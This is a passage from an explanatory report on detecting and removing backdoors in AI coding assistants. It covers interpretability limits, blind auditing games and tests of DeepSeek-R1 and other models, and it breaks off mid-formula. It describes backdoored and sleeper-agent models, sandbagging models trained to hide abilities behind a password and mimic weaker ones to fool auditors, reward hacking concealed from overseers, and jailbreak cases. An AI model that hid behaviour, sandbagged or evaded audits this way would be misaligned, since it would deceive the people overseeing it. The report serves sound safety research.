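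On image classifiers, a simple method that deletes some of the weights scored 0.52. A more elaborate one, which learned to correct the model's activations as it ran, scored above 0.9. Another method, SEAM, trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task from a small set of correct examples. This can restore a classifier with only one task, but a small set of examples is unlikely to restore all of a code assistant's abilities.

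*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to weaken backdoors in language models without knowing their triggers. The defender plants another backdoor with a known trigger. Lin and colleagues found that the known and unknown backdoors then gather in the same region of the model's internal activity, so further training to give normal responses can weaken both. Across several benchmarks, the method cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept performance on ordinary tasks within 0.5% of the original.

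That is a large reduction, but the remaining 4.41% could still matter in a widely used assistant. Suppose that this rate applied to a code backdoor and that each appearance of the trigger had the same independent chance of working. If the trigger came up 100 times, the chance of at least one success would be

$$
1-(1-0.0441)^{100}\approx 0.99
$$

If a scanner has already recovered a trigger, the defender can train the model to ignore it. Chen and colleagues tried this unlearning on the accidental triggers they had found. In UniXcoder's defect-finding task, it reduced the triggers' average success rate from 68% to about 1% without lowering accuracy. Four other defences, which did not start from a recovered trigger, gave inconsistent results. However, unlearning targets the triggers the scanner has found, and the model may have others.

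A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't check how well any of these repairs worked. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair that appears to have worked.

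## Why interpretability cannot yet certify a model as free of backdoors

A company that has scanned and repaired a model still can't be sure it has no backdoor. If the model writes code that controls a pump or a railway signal, the company might want a certificate that it has none. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. In principle it could provide the basis for such a certificate, because an investigator who understood how the model worked would not have to guess a backdoor's trigger. Current methods explain far too little of a large model to make this possible.

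### What certification requires

One input that sets off a backdoor is enough to prove that the backdoor exists. To certify a model as clean, an investigator has to rule out every such input. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the model's answer to the input $x$ contains a serious flaw, a certificate amounts to the claim

$$
q(x)\le\delta \quad\text{for every } x\in X
$$

Here $X$ contains every combination of request and files the assistant might receive, and $\delta$ is the rate of unintentional errors the customer will accept. The claim is false if it fails for even one such combination.

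Ordinary testing cannot establish that a model has no backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in a million. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen tests all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which is still 37% after a million tests and falls below 5% only after about three million. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise the flaw whenever it appears. An attacker can undermine the first assumption. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as American-looking code and the name of a particular company, so that it stays dormant during the developer's tests.

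An explanation of the model's internals could cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only if it were nearly complete. Neel Nanda, head of interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asked in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) whether an investigator would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model, and nobody knows the answer. Measured crudely by weights, understanding 99.9% of Kimi K2.5 would still leave about a billion weights unexplained, more than the total in any of the smallest models that Souly and colleagues backdoored.

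The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable even with white-box access apply only to special kinds of model. They do not rule out certifying that an ordinary language model is free of backdoors, and the known obstacles to doing so are practical.

### Breaking activity into features

Researchers at first hoped that each neuron, or entry in a layer's list of activations, would stand for one concept. Some neurons in image models did. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a car-detecting neuron that responded partly to whether wheel-detecting neurons were active lower in the picture. In language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas, which researchers call superposition. A model can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one with a combination of neurons, but the combinations overlap.

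A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to untangle them. It learns to rewrite a list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few standard patterns, called features:

$$
a = b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i+\varepsilon
$$

The pattern for feature $i$ is $d_i$, and $f_i(a)$ is how strongly that feature is active. On any one token, $f_i(a)$ is zero for almost all features. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the features do not reproduce. Training makes $\varepsilon$ small while keeping the number of active features low. A person or another AI model then labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also strengthen a feature and watch the effect. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden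 Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is an immediate problem for certification because a rare behaviour could depend on it. The explained part cannot be fully trusted either. In the discussion under Nanda's post, one participant pointed out that the exact strengths of the features may carry information that the labels leave out, and that some features may not mean what researchers think. Another said that explanations so far cover at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address.

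The number of features is another problem. By April 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. A person who spent one second on each of a billion features would need about 32 years without a break. AI systems can label features much faster, but then the certificate depends on their labels being right.

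Backdoors add another difficulty because the autoencoder learns its features from the model's activity on a sample of text, which may not contain the trigger. If it doesn't, a feature that responds only to the trigger is never active, so nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn it. Even if the autoencoder had learned the feature, an investigator would see it only by running the model on text that activates it. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, three of the interpretability tools read the model's activity on 50 general prompts, so they could not pick up a response to a trigger that none of those prompts contained.

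An investigator who has versions of the model from before and after a suspect stage of training can do better by comparing the two. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent inferred the subject of a model's extra training far more accurately from differences in activations than from questioning the model. But few customers have a trusted earlier version, and comparing versions doesn't help if the poisoned data was already in pre-training.

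### Tracing circuits

A feature shows that a concept is active, but not what the model does with it. Researchers therefore trace circuits, which are groups of features that influence one another as the model produces an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. A backdoor in a code assistant would presumably have a similar circuit that leads from the trigger to choosing an insecure option.

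An investigator who knows the trigger might trace the backdoor's circuit and confirm that someone had tampered with the model. Without the trigger, the circuit stays inactive, so tracing how the model wrote a thousand secure programs gives no information about it. Researchers have also identified a far smaller share of circuits than of features. Amodei wrote that they had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions, interacting in complex ways. Anthropic was working on automating the search.

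### Explanations that nobody can check

An explanation of a model's behaviour might look complete and still be wrong. Researchers cannot check it directly because they do not know the true causes of the behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations indirectly, on the premise that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

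One automatic system looks for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts and investigates each case with 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names of a function's parameters were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which the system could test.

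Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor also had access to the first model's activations through one of three tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions compared with using the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after several attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better.

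The tools picked up relevant information. In the Gemma case, one tool's output helped by indicating that the model was probably generating a whole number between a minimum and a maximum. But the tools' output almost never included causal claims, and in other cases it left out what mattered or misled the predictor.

Most of these behaviours were simple and visible in the transcripts. A dormant backdoor leaves no sign in a transcript, so a tool that reads activations might help more there. There is no evidence yet that it does, and the result gives little reason to trust the tools' causal claims when nobody can test them by experiment.

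### The 2025 audit and its replays

Researchers can get around the lack of ground truth with a blind audit, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model had learned to exploit mistakes in the system that scored its answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

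Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability productively. The study also included techniques that need no access to activations. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal knowledge that it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data by meaning were key to winning. In one run, an agent came to suspect through interpretability that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed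 this by talking to the model. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated these success rates.

Another agent in that project relied only on hundreds of probing conversations with each model. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to read through many suspicious transcripts.

Both versions of the auditing game were easier than looking for a backdoor. An auditor who knew what to ask about could see the model's odd behavior in its ordinary answers, without needing a secret phrase. Being able to search the training data was also a large advantage, and one that a code assistant's customers would rarely have. Every auditor examined a model that had something hidden in it, so the game could not measure false alarms.

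*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, whereas a backdoor is designed to stay hidden.

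### An audit for conditional behaviour

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a backdoor-like behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran the project with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared the models and trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people received five models and had to decide which were sandbagging, with 160 person-hours available for the first phase.

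To mislead the auditors, the red team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so that their deliberate mistakes looked like a real lack of ability. It also gave the models that were not sandbagging strange but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, question the models and use probes on their activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and labelling all three harmless ones as sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

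The blue team lost the first phase mainly because it relied on transcripts and questioning, which the innocent habits made misleading. Probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests. But the same habits set off false alarms, and the team found the probe results hard to interpret and trust. After the game, when the researchers knew the answers, they tried sparse autoencoders and other methods. Some looked promising, but this is weak evidence that they would have worked without the answers.

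Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on other kinds of question did not work. For a code assistant, the equivalent of the relevant test would be a set of prompts that contain the trigger. The sleeper agents trained on safe examples with prompts set in 2023 still wrote flawed code when the prompt was set in 2024.

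Taylor and colleagues consider their red team a fair stand-in for a malicious developer trying to fool inspectors. The study included only one blue team and ten models, counting those in a practice game, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that determined opponents can defeat a capable team that has full access to the weights.

### Which tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, which made a much larger comparison possible. They planted 14 behaviours, using either example conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the averages across all the models.

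| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from fixed opening words, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

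The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Each uses a second AI model to write widely varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them or used them badly.

Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. One such model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than with ordinary chat.

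One planted behaviour depended on something much like a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no interpretability tool helped. Having the model write users' messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner relies on the same weakness, since it also gets a model to reproduce material from its training. A model that did not reveal its trigger in this way could escape both methods.

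The investigating agent did not always draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably have made better use of such clues, and today's best models are much stronger.

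How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real saboteur's model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow extra training may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one spread more thinly through a model.

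### The dispute over what interpretability can deliver

These audits have contributed to a disagreement between two prominent supporters of the research. Amodei argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He wants a routine check, like a medical scan, that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems. The work on features and circuits and the 2025 audit encouraged him, and he said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI might advance faster than interpretability.

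Nanda had once held a similar view. In his reply of May 2025, he accepted that faking internal activity seems much harder than faking answers, but argued that people who make this point hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns alongside their more regular structure. He thought it would be extremely hard to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to become highly reliable for systems far more capable than people, though he allowed that large numbers of automated AI researchers might produce such a breakthrough.

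He still wanted the research to continue. He thought interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, useful because its errors differ from those of other methods. He also amended his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. The two disagree mainly about how fully researchers can come to understand models, and how soon.

Some replies to Nanda defended more ambitious hopes for interpretability. One commenter argued that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This would solve the problem of proving a negative, but it requires an explanation good enough to perform the model's tasks. Another suggested that questioning works better on research models than on commercial ones, which companies train much harder to give agreeable answers. If so, internal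 evidence might be more trustworthy than a model's answers in real products, even if it isn't in the laboratory.

Amodei and Nanda are mostly concerned with deception that arises unintentionally during training. Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect in one respect, because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, an attacker can design a backdoor to evade known inspection methods. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the tidy part of a model, but a response to one rare phrase seems more likely to belong among the special cases. Even if Anthropic fully met its target of detecting most problems, that would not certify that a particular model had none.

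IFP, a US policy institute, cited the exchange in a 2025 brief as a sign that experts disagree on how to make AI systems safe. The brief also went too far in stating that there were no known strategies for detecting sleeper agents, since Anthropic's probes had already detected them among the company's own test models. There was, however, no known way to certify that a model is not a sleeper agent.

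### Where the matter stands in late 2026

Nanda has become more pessimistic about the most ambitious form of the research. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks it is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Anthropic's 2027 target is close, and the company's researchers are still producing new tools. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning and also work on models that had very different fine-tuning. These reports may help an auditor find hidden behaviours, but the auditor still could not tell whether they were complete.

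Anthropic also uses interpretability in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a new model. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, cite recent claims that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. Both claims are about what a model believed during a particular episode, and neither is a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour. Most of the case studies also lack a comparison with what a reader could have concluded from the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

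Jordan Taylor, who led the sandbagging study, wrote in a personal comment that auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model is aware of, either with white-box techniques or by supplying the opening words of its reply. He warned that conditions today may make this unusually easy. A model that has only learned to write one kind of flaw after one kind of prompt may lack the awareness that these methods rely on.

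The other layers of defence that Nanda recommends, which include reading a model's written reasoning, are already becoming harder to use. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Nanda also noted in 2025 that models can already tell when they are being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

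## What tests of released models have found

In the scanner tests and blind audits, researchers had planted something in the models. Someone testing a model that programmers really use doesn't know whether it has a trigger, so they have to guess one, put it in the prompt and see whether the code gets worse. Most guesses so far have concerned Chinese politics, because many popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that such models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track.

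### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the best-known test, by the US security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike examined DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It downloaded the model and ran it directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results. Press reports of the tests appeared in September, two months before CrowdStrike published its results, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) logged them as an AI incident that month.

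CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as cryptography and database access. The tasks stayed the same while one sentence in the model's background instructions changed. In its plainest form, the sentence told the model that it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system, and some added a place or group, such as Taiwan, Tibet or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. There were 121 versions, and each combination of task and sentence went to the model five times:

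$$
50\times121\times5=30{,}250 \text{ prompts per model}
$$

An AI judge scored the code on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers in the same way. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any added words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, which was respectable for a model of its generation. When the sentence described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or in relative terms

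$$
\frac{27.2-19}{19}\approx 43\%
$$

CrowdStrike called the increase "almost 50%". Its unrounded baseline may have been slightly below 19%, which would bring the relative increase closer to 50%. Either way, about eight more answers in every hundred were vulnerable.

Some individual answers were much worse than these averages suggest. When asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced code that was not valid PHP. Its answer still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt with several sensitive terms to request a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page because R1 had left out the login checks. Every repetition of the request produced severe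 flaws. Similar requests for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then ended with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so this behaviour had to come from the weights.

### What could explain it

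CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also changes how it behaves elsewhere.

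Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a trigger can arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but misbehaved when their background instructions concerned coding. The pattern appeared in two OpenAI models and in DeepSeek-V3.1. However, these models gave bad answers on other subjects after training on insecure code, while CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code.

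The small size of the effect also makes a deliberate backdoor less likely. The models in which Bullwinkel and colleagues planted code backdoors produced vulnerable code on about 90% of prompts with the trigger and usually on 10–15% of prompts without it. The corresponding figures for R1 are 27% and 19%. A saboteur could choose a weak backdoor to avoid detection, but would have little reason to combine it with open refusals that draw attention to the same topics.

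### How strong the evidence is

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, called the result concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out the most extreme cases. The company gave a rate for one very specific prompt but none for prompts that mentioned Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system. Uren assumed that those rates were lower.

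His suspicion matters because the highest of many measurements tends to be high partly by luck. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers. If R1's true rate were 19% for every version, and the answers were independent, the measured rates would still vary with a standard deviation of

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81}{250}}\approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}
$$

The highest of 120 such rates would typically be about 25%. If the Tibet prompt was the worst, much of the published gap could be chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made code significantly less secure. That is stronger evidence, because each finding could be based on several versions of the sentence, but without the rates a reader can't tell how large the effects were.

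The judge is another source of doubt, since its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect. Errors that were equally common with and without the political terms would tend to hide a difference. But if the judge's ratings were harsher for code that mentioned Tibet, they could have created a difference. CrowdStrike reports only the judge's overall accuracy, which can't rule this out.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes an independent attempt to repeat the experiment. It found no such effect, though gersonkroiz warns that the method might be at fault. A commenter who looked at the shared data concluded that R1 was writing insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words. A baseline that high leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% also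 shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the grading.

Politicians drew conclusions that went well beyond the data. Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a US congressman, said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". CrowdStrike had found no evidence that the party or DeepSeek intended the effect.

### SecDrift and infrastructure sectors

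*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming an infrastructure sector changes the security of a model's code. If the words "industrial control system" made code less secure on their own, every utility would be affected, not only one in Tibet. The study used nine Python tasks, each chosen to invite one well-known type of flaw, and eight of the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

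Each task came in three forms. The first was a neutral request, such as searching a database for matching records. The second was the same request in the sector's vocabulary, so that "users" might become "grid operators". The third was a realistic request from someone in the sector, such as a nuclear plant employee looking up equipment for maintenance. Testing each form five times on each of seven models made 5,355 evaluations. A program counted as vulnerable if either of two static analysis tools flagged it.

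The tools flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts, 13.2% of those from prompts with only the vocabulary changed, and 11.4% of those from the realistic requests. The difference between the neutral prompts and the realistic requests was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and no sector's rate differed significantly from the neutral rate.

| Sector | Programs flagged | p-value against neutral prompts |
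|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 9.4% | 0.12 |
| Communications | 10.0% | 0.21 |
| Finance | 11.0% | 0.34 |
| Healthcare | 11.4% | 0.41 |
| Government | 11.5% | 0.41 |
| Defence | 12.0% | 0.59 |
| Energy | 12.4% | 0.69 |
| Nuclear | 13.5% | 0.89 |

Most of the overall gap came from two tasks, loading a configuration file and reading a file by name. The realistic requests had changed the requirements of these tasks, so the sector wording may not have contributed to the gap. Without the two tasks, the rates were 2.2% for neutral prompts and 2.5% for sector prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also wrote requests from online shops and online schools, which are not critical infrastructure, and the tools flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs. The model used had a more consistent effect. Among the five models that answered every prompt, the share of flagged programs ranged from 11.6%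 to 16.1%.

Static analysis misses many flaws, and the tools had flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks. The two researchers read 90 unflagged programs from those tasks and found that 24 were vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs from one task, which displayed users' text on a web page without making it safe, and 7 of the 15 from another, which used weak cryptography. The earlier poisoned assistants had also misled programmers about cryptography. The hidden flaws were no more common with sector prompts (6 of 32) than with neutral ones (8 of 29), though the samples are too small to rule out a difference.

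### Why the two studies are compatible

CrowdStrike reported an effect and SecDrift found none, but SecDrift varied the sector and left politics out. CrowdStrike's list included prompts for an industrial control system and a critical infrastructure system without any political addition. Rates for those prompts would allow a direct comparison, but CrowdStrike did not publish them. The published results therefore don't show how much of the rise to 27.2% came from "Tibet" and how much from "industrial control system".

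SecDrift also reveals very little about DeepSeek-R1, which wrote code for only 327 of its 765 prompts (43%). Just ten of those programs came from neutral prompts. The tools flagged six of the 327 programs (1.8%), but that rate doesn't show that the model is secure, because it returned nothing for over half of its prompts. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, returned nothing for any prompt. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran attribute the empty answers to the models. Their limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have contributed, because both models reason before they answer and could have reached the limit before writing any code.

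The two studies may not have examined the same version of R1. CrowdStrike ran the public weights, while SecDrift accessed the model through Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two versions on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. Only the public version's answers differed clearly from those of other, mostly Western models. This doesn't show that the two versions write different code, but it is a reason not to assume that they behave alike.

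Even with full output from R1, SecDrift might have missed an effect as small as CrowdStrike's. With about 240 programs per sector, it could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a study needs roughly 410 answers for each of the two prompts being compared, which is more than either study had for any single combination.

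### Later tests of Chinese code models

Two companies have since reported results that resemble CrowdStrike's. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It measured how each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US government agency. The score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for two other Chinese models, while Claude's fell by 18%. The score of Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2, did not change, and Kimi performed best overall.

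The technical appendix gives reasons to doubt these figures. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, largely because the models refused so many requests. If a model refuses more requests under one description of the customer than another, the remaining answers may not be comparable. The appendix also gives no margins of error, and a 5% change in a score could easily be due to chance. Booz Allen says that the models did not generate backdoors and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The company, which sells AI evaluation services, nevertheless recommends banning the models from government and critical infrastructure.

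Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, used a stricter measure, counting flaws only if an attack worked. His company, Hirundo, had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer, and then attacked each service with ready-made exploits. Services built for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those built for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that one user could see all the other users' private data was 28% higher. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap for the US contractor.

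Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation that such gaps are a side effect of political training, since undoing that training should reduce them, whereas a separate backdoor might well survive. But the experiment used one small model, one task and 190 services per customer for the main comparisons, and Hirundo sells the alteration. Luria also describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies as early evidence of backdoors, which neither company had claimed.

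### Government evaluations

In September 2025, the main US government tester, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1, on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. In a simulation, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common technique for getting round safety training, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

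An outsider can exploit these weaknesses through the prompt. Hijacking an agent is a form of prompt injection, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. CAISI's key findings included no test of whether the models wrote worse code under particular conditions.

Later evaluations also concentrated on other questions. In May 2026, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI did examine the security of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI tested how well Kimi K3 could turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi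 K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A model can do well on all these tests and still have a backdoor. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### Text planted in public repositories

Banerjee and Aarne cite the case closest to real-world data poisoning, in which text in public code repositories later affected DeepSeek-R1. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the original account. Pliny had published a collection of prompts for getting round the safety training of more than 25 models. In January 2025, users found that R1 would drop its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny and this practice of "liberating" models. R1 did this without searching the internet, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned the behaviour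 from the repositories during training.

This is plausible, since AI developers collect public code on a large scale, but the evidence is weak. The account doesn't report any inspection of DeepSeek's training data or any comparison with a model trained without the repositories. R1 could have learned about Pliny from social media or news coverage. The prompt also told the model to behave as if it had no restrictions, which may have been enough by itself, since CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. Trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's would have been a simple control.

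In a similar case from the same period, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics by placing text online that the model found with its search tool. Some observers mistook this for poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher quoted by The Stack, classed it as indirect prompt injection, though he added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

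Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek case as a successful backdoor and proof that such attacks are already happening. Their only source is the account that Pliny co-wrote. The case is better described as a probable example of public text influencing a model. It involved a way around safety training, and nobody has reported that it made R1 write insecure code.

### The search for a confirmed case

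As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly backdooring a released model to make it write vulnerable code. The known examples are open demonstrations. In 2025, for instance, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presented "BadSeek", an open-weight coding model altered to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote, and explained what it did.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because confirmation is difficult. An investigator would first have to find a condition that reliably makes the code worse, as CrowdStrike tried to do. The investigator would then need evidence that somebody intended the effect, such as poisoned training examples, records of the training run or a confession. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal any of this evidence. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, yet CrowdStrike could not determine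 why the model behaved as it did.

### What a test can show when the trigger is unknown

A tester who guesses the trigger of a strong backdoor needs very little data to detect it. If a model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time normally and 90% of the time with the trigger, ten answers to prompts without the trigger would usually include about two vulnerable programs, and ten answers to prompts with it would include about nine.

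Without a good guess, the tester can only hope that the trigger turns up among varied prompts and raises the overall rate. Let $b$ be the rate of vulnerable code without the trigger, $a$ the rate with it, and $\tau$ the share of test prompts that contain it. The overall rate is

$$
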